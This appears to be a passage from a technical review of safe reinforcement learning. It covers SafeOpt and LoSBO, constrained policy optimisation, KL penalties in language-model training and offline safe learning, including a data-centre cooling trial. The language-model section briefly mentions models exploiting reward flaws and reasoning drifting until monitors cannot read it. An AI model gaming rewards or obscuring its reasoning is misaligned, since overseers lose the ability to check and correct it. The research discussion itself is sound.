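The kernel's settings raise a similar difficulty. One setting, the length scale, determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. The 2026 review recommends adjusting such settings as data come in, which is normal practice in Bayesian optimisation, but SafeOpt's proof assumes they are fixed and correct. When Fiedler and colleagues used a length scale four times too long, violations occurred even though β came from the formula.

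### Replacing the norm with a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, whose safety does not depend on the Gaussian process at all. A function is Lipschitz if its slope has a limit. LoSBO needs that limit, L, and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. If a trial at θ gives a measured score y, then for any other setting θ′

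$$f(\theta')\;\ge\; f(\theta)-L\,|\theta'-\theta|\;\ge\; y-E-L\,|\theta'-\theta|$$

The agent declares θ′ safe if the last expression is at least h. With a measured score of 0.6, noise of at most 0.1 and a maximum slope of 2, it again certifies settings within 0.25. If both limits are correct and the starting settings are safe, the agent never tries an unsafe setting. This holds with certainty, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability. The agent still uses the Gaussian process, but only to choose which safe setting to try next, so users can tune β without affecting safety.

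On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, only 0.02% of runs could not start, and the final score was 90.9% of the best possible. That is better than every version of SafeOpt in the table. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated each slope limit from the true function and added 10%, which nobody could do with a real machine. They also have not proved that LoSBO will find the best reachable setting, and they suspect it would fail to explore properly in some contrived cases, though they saw none in their experiments.

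Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that users usually don't know the slope limit or the noise limit either. Fiedler and colleagues reply that engineers can at least interpret a slope limit, and may be able to derive one from physics or a detailed simulation. This seems an advantage over the norm, but a wrong slope limit causes the same error as in the example with a true slope of 4. The agent cannot safely measure the limit for itself, because the trials needed to estimate it would already have to be safe.

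The slope can also be very steep near the boundary between stable and unstable settings. In the balancing machine from the discussion of fixed ranges, with b at 1, a gain of 0.21 shrinks the tilt by 1% per step, while a gain of 0.19 makes it grow by 1%. After 1,000 steps, the first machine is upright and the second has fallen over, so a score based on the final tilt would change sharply between the two gains.

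### Estimating the norm from trials

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) still use the norm but estimate it during learning. After each trial, they generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, allowing for noise, and calculate the norm of each. They discard up to about 80 of the largest norms as outliers and use the largest remaining one as B. Each new trial further constrains the random functions, so the estimate usually becomes tighter. B also limits how fast the score can change between two settings, so the method needs no separate slope limit.

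Tokmak and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe with a stated probability, but only by assuming that the norm of the real score function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. They concede that nobody can check this assumption, because a real machine has one fixed score function and nobody has access to the distribution that produced it. How the user generates the random functions is in effect a prior belief about the machine. This belief may be easier to interpret than a single number for the norm, but it is still an assumption about trials that nobody has run.

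The guarantee is also fairly loose. With the paper's values, users can be 99% confident that the agent's probability of avoiding all violations is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. An 11% chance of a crash during training would be too high for many expensive robots. Users could choose stricter values, but exploration would be slower.

The method did better in experiments than this figure requires, underestimating the norm only twice in a test with 200 artificial functions. But the researchers built those functions much like the random ones, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would do on machines for which the assumption is wrong. On another artificial function, with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt broke the safety limit when they set B to 1 and missed the best setting when they set it to 25. The new method avoided both problems.

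They also tested the method on six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged walker. For each task they first trained a neural-network policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then changed the simulation, for example by adding wind. The old policy was still safe but no longer optimal, and the method learned a constant correction to add to each action. It improved the reward on all six tasks without breaking the safety limit. SafeOpt with a small B often broke the limit, sometimes by crashing the lander, and with a large B it usually explored very little or stopped early. On a real Furuta pendulum, the new method tuned two gains over 30 trials and used only safe settings.

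Other recent methods still take the norm as given. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes the user knows it exactly. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) assumes a known upper limit, though it no longer requires a separate slope limit. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) also addresses how to estimate the norm, which remains an active research problem.

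### Why the method suits only a few parameters

SafeOpt checks every setting on a grid, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 100 values for each of two gains, which makes 10,000 settings. Three gains would need a million, and eight would need 10¹⁶. With a coarser grid, the nearest untested setting may be too far away for the agent to declare it safe. Fiedler and colleagues put the practical limit at about three parameters.

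Fiedler and colleagues avoid the grid with a variant of LoSBO called LoS-GP-UCB. In LoSBO, each trial shows that a ball of settings around the one tested is safe, with a radius that depends on the score and the slope limit. The variant searches inside each ball with standard optimisation software, so it never has to list all the settings. It performed only slightly worse than LoSBO on functions of one parameter, and they also ran it on test functions with up to ten parameters.

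Tokmak and colleagues keep the grid but divide the problem into small cubes around the settings already tried, each with its own grid and estimate of the norm. Because the score function is often smoother near safe settings than near unstable ones, the local norm can be much lower than the global one, which lets the agent take larger steps. They tuned up to eight parameters in simulation this way, while SafeOpt made no noticeable progress on the tasks with six and eight parameters.

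Even with faster computation, each trial gives little information about a large parameter space. Suppose every parameter ranges from 0 to 1, and a trial in the middle shows that all settings within a distance of 0.25 are safe. This covers half of the space with one parameter, about 20% with two, and only about 0.0002% with ten. The neural networks in the experiments by Tokmak and colleagues have far more than ten weights, and the agent left all of them unchanged. On the walker, it adjusted only eight numbers, one for each motor.

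## Do small policy updates keep learning safe?

When researchers train a whole neural network, they usually change the agent's policy only slightly at each update. They hope that a policy that behaves almost like a safe one will be almost as safe.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

A small change in a policy's parameters can cause a large change in its behaviour. Suppose a helicopter's policy chooses between climbing and descending, and descends with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), where x is the altitude in metres and w is a weight. If w is 0, the helicopter descends half the time at any altitude. Increasing w to 0.05 raises the probability of descending to 51% at 1 metre and to 99% at 100 metres. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues note that the performance of neural-network policies can collapse after a bad update.

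Many methods therefore limit the change in the action probabilities instead. They usually measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in a state s is

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]=\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

where π is the old policy and π′ the new one. The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. If the helicopter descends 50% of the time under the old policy and 57% under the new one, the divergence is about 0.01.

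A divergence limit of 0.01 can still be dangerous because it allows the probability of a rare action to rise from 0.1% to 0.8%. If that action causes a crash, the agent will crash that way eight times as often. Each update starts from the latest policy, so a dozen updates could raise the probability to more than half. Most algorithms also limit only the average divergence over the states the agent visits. Raising an action's probability from 50% to 100% in one state gives a divergence of 0.69 there, but adds only 0.007 to the average if the agent spends 1% of its time in that state.

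### From mixed policies to clipped updates

The idea goes back to conservative policy iteration, an algorithm that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. When their agent finds a promising new policy, it doesn't switch to it completely. It follows the new policy with a small probability and the old one otherwise. Kakade and Langford also showed that the difference in expected reward between any two policies is

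$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The advantage A is the extra total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a once and then returns to the old policy. The average is hard to estimate because it covers the states that the *new* policy would visit, while the agent has data only from the old one. If the two policies behave similarly, they visit similar states, and the old data give a good estimate.

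*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced the algorithm TRPO and extended the improvement guarantee from mixture policies to all stochastic policies. The proof uses a penalty on the divergence between the old and new policies, but TRPO sets a fixed limit δ on it because this allows larger updates. The policies within this limit form the trust region, where the agent relies on its estimates.

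*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the standard algorithm PPO replaces the limit with a simpler penalty or clipping rule. The clipped version uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. With a clipping range of 20%, if an action had a probability of 10% and did better than average, raising its probability above 12% does not improve the training objective any further. The probability can still rise above 12%, because an update made for one state can also change the policy in others.

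### Adding a cost limit to each update

TRPO and PPO consider only the reward. Achiam and colleagues added a separate limit on cost, in an algorithm called Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Ideally, each update finds the policy with the highest estimated reward that satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

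Here π_k is the current policy, d is the budget, A_c is the advantage measured in cost instead of reward, and the bar denotes an average over states. The left-hand side of the first condition is the predicted cost of the new policy. If the current policy has a cost of 20 and the budget is 25, an update may raise the predicted cost by at most 5.

An exact search over neural networks would be too slow, so the algorithm approximates it:

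1. The agent runs its current policy and estimates its cost, along with how reward, cost and KL divergence change with each parameter.
2. It treats reward and cost as straight-line functions of the parameters, and the divergence as a quadratic one, and calculates the best step within both limits.
3. It shortens the step if necessary until estimates from the recorded runs satisfy both limits.
4. If no step within the trust region can meet the budget, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost and ignores reward.

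Achiam and colleagues also build in a safety margin. They increase the cost by a learned prediction of how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe state soon, so that the agent reacts before a violation occurs.

### How much the cost bound guarantees

The prediction can be wrong because the new policy visits different states. Achiam and colleagues prove that, if an update satisfies both conditions exactly, the true cost of the new policy is at most

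$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Each state has an average cost advantage for the new policy's actions, and ε is the largest absolute value of that average across all states. The agent does not know ε in advance.

With typical values, the bound is too loose to be useful. If δ is 0.01, γ is 0.99 and ε is 1, the added term is 0.141 × 0.99 × 1 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost of *any* policy is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound permits even a policy that incurs the maximum cost at every step. With a budget of 25, the bound falls below 100 only if ε is below about 0.05. An ε of 1 isn't especially pessimistic, since one bad action can lead to many costly steps.

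δ would have to be about 5 billionths to bring the added term down to 1. Each update could then raise an action's probability from 50% to only about 50.005%. Achiam and colleagues derived an update that guarantees both higher reward and a cost within budget, but they expected its steps to be too small in practice, so they proposed CPO as an approximation. The proof also doesn't cover estimation errors or recovery steps.

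### What happens during training

In the CPO paper's own simulations, the method worked much better than the bound suggests. A point robot, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid were trained to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. In every task, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and then kept it close. A rival method that adjusted a penalty during training usually met the limit by the end, but when its ant learned to run, the cost jumped before the penalty had risen enough to prevent it. Fixed penalties did worse. The ant's costs were enormous with a penalty weight of 1, and it never learned to earn reward when the weight was 5.

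Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested CPO on harder tasks. Safety Gym, their test suite, has three simulated robots: a point that moves in a plane, a wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. The robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving obstacles. The layout changes in every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route. The researchers counted the steps with an unsafe contact and set a limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

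The table shows averages over the 18 tasks, with standard PPO set to 1. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the budget, and the cost rate covers all of training.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with adjusted penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
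| TRPO with adjusted penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

PPO and TRPO limit the size of each update, yet they have the highest costs in the table. CPO reduced the cost rate by only about a third and exceeded the budget on nearly every task. On the Doggo tasks, its final excess cost was slightly higher than PPO's. The methods with adjusted penalties roughly met the budget, which contradicts the 2017 result, but they earned far less reward. PPO with such a penalty earned almost no reward on the Doggo tasks.

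Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's poor results to approximation errors. The comparison was somewhat unfair to CPO because they left out the learned prediction of danger, which had almost completely made up for these errors in 2017. They also tuned the settings by hand and warn that the results may not show each algorithm at its best. Still, Achiam writes in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and led to work on better ways of adjusting the penalty.

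An adjusted penalty rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break the limit while the penalty is still adapting. It recommends additional safeguards for physical systems. A more basic problem, according to Ray and colleagues, is that standard algorithms that don't reuse old data have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

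Newer experiments found similar results. In *SteinGate* (2026), CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit, with frequent violations during training. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared eleven existing methods with a new one that adjusts the strength of each correction to how steeply cost changes with the parameters. With a cost limit of 25, CPO's cost ended at 33.3 on a task where a car presses buttons, and at about 27 on two tasks where robots reach goals. The new method's cost ended below 25 on all nine tasks. However, the paper's count of how often each method broke the limit excludes the first 30% of training, when the agent knows least.

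A budget of 25 unsafe steps makes little sense if a single one could injure someone. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) therefore sets the budget to zero. On two tasks with many hazards, CPO's final policies completed 86% and 82% of episodes without a violation, but their average reward was negative. Wagner and colleagues found that CPO spent much of its training on recovery steps, which ignore reward. Their method requires each update to make only part of the possible reduction in cost. It earned positive rewards on both tasks but completed only 68% and 66% of episodes without a violation. They assume training takes place in simulation and explicitly do not try to make exploration safe.

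*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that reduced the violation rate on a car navigation task to 0.48%, compared with 6.56% for a rival method, but with slightly less reward. The rate fell quickly early in training on this task, but became low only towards the end on two others, with a four-legged robot and a racing car.

### Step sizes that guarantee improvement

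Instead of setting a fixed limit on KL divergence, an agent can calculate how far it may move before reward could fall. Let g be the gradient of the expected reward, which points in the direction of steepest improvement, and let L limit how fast the gradient can change from one setting to the next. A step of α times the gradient then guarantees

$$J(\theta+\alpha g)\;\ge\; J(\theta)+\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\alpha L}{2}\Big)\|g\|^2$$

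The expected reward rises for any α below 2/L, as long as the gradient is not zero. For example, if the gradient has norm 2 and L is 100, an α of 0.01 raises the expected reward by at least 0.02.

Papini (2020), in *Safe Policy Optimization*, develops guarantees of this kind for common types of policy, with step sizes that adapt during training. In practice, an agent has to estimate the gradient from noisy trials. If the error could be larger than the gradient, no step is guaranteed to help. The gradient usually shrinks as the policy gets close to the optimum, and measuring a gradient half as large with the same relative accuracy takes about four times as many trials. Papini studies this trade-off between safety and the number of trials, as well as weaker guarantees that allow a limited drop in performance. All the tests used simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

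Even a perfect guarantee of this kind covers only the expected reward. If a delivery drone gets more reward for flying faster, its reward can rise at every update while it crashes more often. Ray and colleagues reject steady improvement in reward as a measure of safety because it combines how well the agent does its task with how much harm it causes.

### A rover that checks each policy first

An experiment with a search-and-rescue rover shows that limiting how much a policy changes is different from limiting harm. In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016) taught the rover to cross a wooden pallet by tilting the flippers on its tracks. The policy had only six parameters. In each round, the algorithm drew about 150 parameter settings from a probability distribution, tried them in a simulator, and shifted the distribution towards those with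 high rewards. It limited the KL divergence between the old and new distributions. A further constraint was supposed to keep at least 80% of the runs safe, meaning that the rover did not tip over, land hard or hit anything with its delicate parts.

In two runs without the safety constraint, the share of safe trials quickly dropped to almost zero, although the limit on KL divergence was still in place. The fastest ways across the pallet were unsafe, and the algorithm reached them in small steps. With the constraint, the share of safe trials improved but stayed below 80% most of the time.

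Pecka and colleagues could still train the real rover because they checked every policy in a simulator before running it. They designed the simulator so that it might reject a safe policy but should never accept an unsafe one. If a policy failed the check, they drew another. The average reward on the real rover was 0.73 in the first round of ten runs and 0.85 in the second, compared with 0.80 in simulation. The protection came from the simulator, so it depended on how well the simulator represented the ground, the tracks and the robot.

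### The KL penalty in language model training

Developers of language models also use KL divergence when they train with reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, and each action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Some keep each update close to the previous policy, as in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses a trust region. Many also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training:

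$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{reward}\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

The trust region moves with the policy, so it limits only the change per update, whereas the penalty discourages drift throughout training. Developers choose β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalyst research, uses the penalty in training to prevent degraded language, broken formatting and outputs that exploit flaws in the reward.

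The penalty measures how far the model moves from the reference model, whether or not the change is harmful. If the reference model gives dangerous instructions in 1% of its answers and training raises this to 50%, the divergence is at least 1.6. The same minimum applies if training raises the share of answers that begin with a friendly greeting from 1% to 50%. Continuing to give dangerous instructions in 1% of answers adds no penalty. The safety that the penalty provides therefore depends on how safe the reference model is.

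Small policy updates do seem to make training more stable. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning, and penalizes moving away from a reference model so that the model does not suddenly learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The paper regularly replaces the reference with the current model, which turns the penalty into something like a trust region and allows drift to build up. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), performance dropped substantially without such a penalty. But that experiment also stopped updating the reference, so it does not show how much of the drop was due to removing the penalty.

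A model can also lose abilities with little penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the penalty applies to outputs the reference model would rarely produce, but not to useful outputs the trained model has stopped producing. Suppose the reference model solves a type of problem by four methods equally often, and the trained model uses only one. The divergence is then only about 1.4 for the whole answer, whatever its length. A very strong penalty doesn't solve this, because it discourages helpful changes as much as harmful ones.

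In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. They prove that the pressure to earn reward does not limit how far the language of a model's written reasoning can drift. In their experiments, odd or apparently nonsensical language appeared when the model had to learn reasoning that its original version could not produce. This matters for safety because people and monitoring programs read the reasoning to see what a model is doing. Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on this drift also limits the expected reward, so a penalty strong enough to keep the reasoning readable may limit the model's performance.

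## Is it safe to learn from recorded data?

An agent that changes its policy in small steps still has to try each new policy to learn from it. Batch learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, avoids these trials. The agent receives a fixed set of records, each with a state, an action, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state. It learns a policy from these records without acting, so a mistake during learning harms nobody. Suitable records are often plentiful because existing controllers and human drivers produce them every day.

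Learning from recorded data moves the risk to data collection and the first deployment. The records come from a baseline policy, such as a human operator or an existing controller, and every accident in them really happened. When the learned policy first runs, it may differ from the baseline policy in thousands of states at once. An agent that learned by acting would already have tested many of these changes.

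### Why untried actions look better than they are

Suppose nobody has tried ten of the actions available in some state. All ten are worth 0, but the agent has to guess their values, and its guesses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest guess is then about 1.5 on average, or about 2.5 if there are 100 untried actions. An agent that picks the action with the highest guess therefore usually picks one it has overestimated. If it could act, it would try the action and learn that it is worth 0. A batch learner can't try the action, and more records of the usual actions don't correct the error.

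The error also spreads. Many algorithms estimate the value Q of an action by repeating the update

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where r is the recorded reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The maximum picks the best-looking action in the next state, tried or not, so an overestimate there raises the value of every action that leads to it. In the example, if fresh errors of the same size arise at every update, the average overestimate settles at 1.54γ/(1 − γ). This is about 14 if γ is 0.9 and about 152 if γ is 0.99.

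Unlike rewards, which tend to be overestimated, the cost of the action that looks safest tends to be underestimated. If ten untried actions all have a true cost of 2, the lowest estimate can be about 0.5.

### Three ways to distrust unfamiliar actions

One remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. The algorithm TD3+BC does this by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\alpha\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\|\pi(s)-a\|^2\big]$$

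where D is the set of records and Q is rescaled to a standard size. The second term penalizes the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, and a larger α loosens the tie. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, measured what happens when it becomes too loose. They used nine simulated locomotion tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. The mean score was 66.6 with α up to 3, 41.9 with α between 3 and 20, and 19.3 with α between 20 and 80. In the loosest range, two thirds of the combinations of task and setting scored below 20.

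A very tight tie doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent then mostly copies the baseline policy, including its faults. Choi and colleagues also trained a chain of four policies, in which the first was tied to the records and each later one only to the policy before it. The last policy averaged 79.9 in the middle range of tie strengths but only 41.4 in the loosest range. These scores show that the value estimates became unreliable, but they don't show how much harm followed because they measure only reward.

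Another remedy is to lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the best-known version, CQL, which, when fitting the values, penalizes high ones for the actions that the learned policy would choose. The penalty mostly affects untried actions because the values of recorded actions must also fit the recorded rewards, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. If the penalty lowers the estimate for the untried action from 1.5 to −0.5, the agent will prefer a recorded action worth 0.2.

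With a suitable penalty weight, CQL's estimate of its policy's value is provably no higher than the true value. In the tighter version, this holds only for the policy's average value in a state, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high. Underestimating reward also doesn't prevent an agent from underestimating harm, so to be cautious about harm it has to raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions.

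In the remaining remedy, the agent trains several models of the environment on the same records and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. It can then subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, or plan for the worst prediction. If three models predict that a manoeuvre will leave the helicopter at heights of 12, 11 and 3 metres, a cautious agent plans for 3. This fails if all the models make the same mistake, which can happen in situations the records don't cover.

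### When the records contain no accidents

Careful operators produce records with few or no accidents, which makes it harder to learn what to avoid. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator who stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The record ends in a state that looks safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle if the operator had not stepped in. Nothing in the data marks that state as unrecoverable.

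Each remedy is less effective when the recorded data contains no harmful events. A policy kept close to the recorded safe actions can still drift into a state from which no recovery was recorded. A cautious estimate of harm must be fitted to data in which every value is zero. A model can predict where the robot will be, but not whether being there is harmful.

Xue and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing all unsafe data from the records for 17 simulated navigation and running tasks. They counted a finished policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per episode, a limit shown as 1 in the table. The CCAC method estimates costs cautiously, and FISOR is designed to choose only actions after which the agent can stay safe.

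| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the records | 0 of 17 | 4.44 | 0.36 |
| CCAC | 3 of 17 | 12.55 | 0.08 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 of 17 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

Even copying purely safe behaviour exceeded the limit on every task.

PROCO, the researchers' own addition, uses a large language model to supply the knowledge of danger missing from the data. The language model reads a description of the safety rule and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule. The researchers check that this function flags all 100 unsafe examples they held back. The agent then uses its learned models to simulate short continuations of the recorded episodes, and keeps those that end in a violation to learn from.

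This reduced FISOR's average cost by 94%, but it also reduced its reward by 72%. The remaining cost was about 6 per episode, although the stated aim was zero. PROCO's main proof assumes that the true dynamics always lie within the range of the models' predictions, and Xue and colleagues concede that this is rarely true in practice. The results also depended on which language model wrote the cost function.

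### Putting a limit on cost

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, presented the first general method for learning from records under explicit cost limits. It treats the problem as a bargaining game between a policy and a price on cost:

1. The agent sets a price for each unit of cost and learns the policy with the highest reward minus priced cost.
2. It estimates from the records how much cost this policy would incur.
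3. If the estimate is over the limit, the price rises. If it is under, the price falls.
4. The agent repeats these steps until the average of all its policies is nearly optimal.

The result is a mixture of policies. Before each run, the agent draws one at random and follows it. The limit applies to the average over the draws, so some of the policies may exceed it. Le and colleagues say that users can instead choose the single policy with the best estimates.

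Everything depends on the second step, since the records come from a different policy. Le and colleagues train a function to predict the policy's total cost, using the recorded cost at each step plus the function's own prediction for the next state. Once the fitting has run long enough, and if the function is flexible enough, the error of the estimate is, with high probability, at most

$$\big|\hat J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{\gamma\,\beta}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\;\epsilon$$

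Here ε is the error in fitting the data, and β measures how much more often some policy could reach a situation than that situation occurs in the records. If γ is 0.99, the fraction is about 1,000 even when β is 1. Keeping the estimate within 0.01 of the true cost would require an ε of about 0.00001, and halving ε takes roughly four times as much data. The bound describes the worst case, and real errors may be much smaller.

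A more basic problem is that the proof requires the factor β to be finite. Le and colleagues give a simple condition that is sufficient but stricter than necessary: the dynamics are random enough, and the baseline policy takes every action with at least some minimum probability in every state. For the helicopter with one fatal action in four, a minimum of 0.1% per step would mean at least a 9.5% chance of a crash every 100 steps. The guarantee is therefore easiest to obtain from data collected through dangerous exploration. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) object that users cannot verify such assumptions or easily satisfy them.

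In a simulated icy 8-by-8 grid with holes, Le and colleagues recorded 5,000 runs of a policy that often took random wrong steps. They set a limit of 0.1 on the expected cost of falling into a hole, about three quarters of the recorded policy's cost. The learned policy always met the limit and reached the goal about as well as an agent trained online without the limit. But the recorded runs must have included roughly 670 falls or more. In a simulated car race with limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane, policies from the first few rounds of the calculation broke the braking limit, but later ones met both limits.

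### How well current methods keep to a limit

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) compared nine methods on eight simulated tasks from DSRL, a standard benchmark. In these tasks, robots run between two boundaries or follow a circle without leaving a safe area. The researchers set a strict cost limit of 5 per episode, which appears as 1 in the table. They trained each method three times per task and ran each policy for 20 episodes.

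| Method | Approach | Tasks within the limit | Average cost on its worst task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | Copies only the safe records | 1 of 8 | 4.72 | 0.46 |
| BEAR-Lag | Adjusts a penalty on cost | 1 of 8 | 30.17 | 0.46 |
| COptiDICE | Reweights the recorded steps | 1 of 8 | 17.40 | 0.55 |
| CDT | Predicts actions for a requested reward and cost | 2 of 8 | 6.59 | 0.61 |
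| CCAC | Adapts to the given cost limit | 4 of 8 | 24.57 | 0.59 |
| CPQ | Treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe | 5 of 8 | 2.35 | 0.30 |
| CAPS | Switches between trained policies | 6 of 8 | 5.70 | 0.43 |
| FISOR | Chooses actions it predicts are safe | 6 of 8 | 2.52 | 0.37 |
| O3SRL | Learns which penalty weight to use | 8 of 8 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

This experiment included unsafe records, unlike the previous one, but most methods still exceeded the limit on at least half of the tasks or came close to doing so.

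The new method, O3SRL, was the only one to keep average cost within the limit on every task. It uses the same game between policy and penalty, but chooses among five fixed penalties by trial and error on the recorded data. This avoids estimating each policy's cost from the data, which Chemingui and colleagues consider too unstable, but it also means users get no estimate of the cost before deployment. The experiments also used the last policy trained, not the averaged policy that the proof covers.

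The average cost can be below the limit even when some of the policies are unsafe. On a task with a running drone, O3SRL's cost over three training runs had a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, two of the policies must have had a cost of about zero and the third a cost of about 2, twice the limit. An operator who trained only one policy might have got the unsafe one.

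Some newer methods aim for no violations at all. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the expected total cost to be exactly zero, which rules out rare disasters as well as frequent small violations. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) judges safety state by state, but from records that contain both safe and unsafe episodes. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method that uses a learned estimate of each action's cost to remove unsafe actions from the agent's choices. Making this estimate less accurate raised violations only slightly. Aiming for zero violations doesn't guarantee them, since an agent has to judge from limited data whether a policy meets the target. FISOR also aims for zero, but it exceeded even the limit of 5 on two tasks.

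### A field trial in a data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested batch learning on real equipment. They controlled the cooling in two server rooms that ran a large video website at a commercial data centre in China. Each room had 10 or 11 cooling units, and the policy set the fan speed and water valve of each. The air in the cold aisles, which feeds the servers, had to stay below 25 °C.

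The agent learned from about 320,000 samples, mostly produced by the existing controllers, recorded over 20 months in one room and 15 months in the other. Because such controllers vary their behaviour little, Zhan and colleagues built knowledge of the rooms into their model, including which sensors and cooling units affect one another. They kept the policy close to recorded actions and penalized high temperatures in the reward. They did not set a separate limit on safety violations or prove that the policy was safe.

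They also introduced the policy gradually. They tested candidate policies on the records and inspected the proposed actions without carrying them out. The operator then let the policy control four units per room while the existing controllers ran the others. When that worked, the policy controlled six units, and finally all of them. To avoid sudden changes, the system averaged each action with the previous four.

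Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, Zhan and colleagues observed no temperature violations. The ratio of the cooling units' energy use to that of the servers was 14% to 21% lower than under the existing controllers. The largest savings, 20% and 21%, came from tests in which the policy controlled every unit, but these tests lasted only about 55 and 24 hours. They took place in autumn, while the comparison figures came from two days in May. Energy use still clearly fell when the policy took over, with the server load and water temperature steady.

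This is better evidence than a simulation, but 2,000 hours is not long for a data centre. If violations occurred independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every 670 hours (four weeks). For some of that time, the existing controllers were still running most of the units and could have made up for mistakes.

Zhan and colleagues compared methods on a small test system with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where overheating mattered less. They lowered the temperature limit to 22 °C and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Their method had no violations. CQL saved energy but did poorly at keeping the temperature down, although it tries to estimate values cautiously.

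Other field evidence is limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials of cooling control in two commercial buildings, where the agent trained offline because exploring in an occupied building would be expensive and unsafe. The survey notes that these are two experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise concludes that evidence from deployments lags behind the development of algorithms.

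### Learning in rounds

Developers can use the records from a deployed policy to train the next one. Zhan and colleagues' system, for example, allows retraining every few months. People can review each new policy before it runs, and may ask for statistical evidence that it is no worse than the baseline policy.

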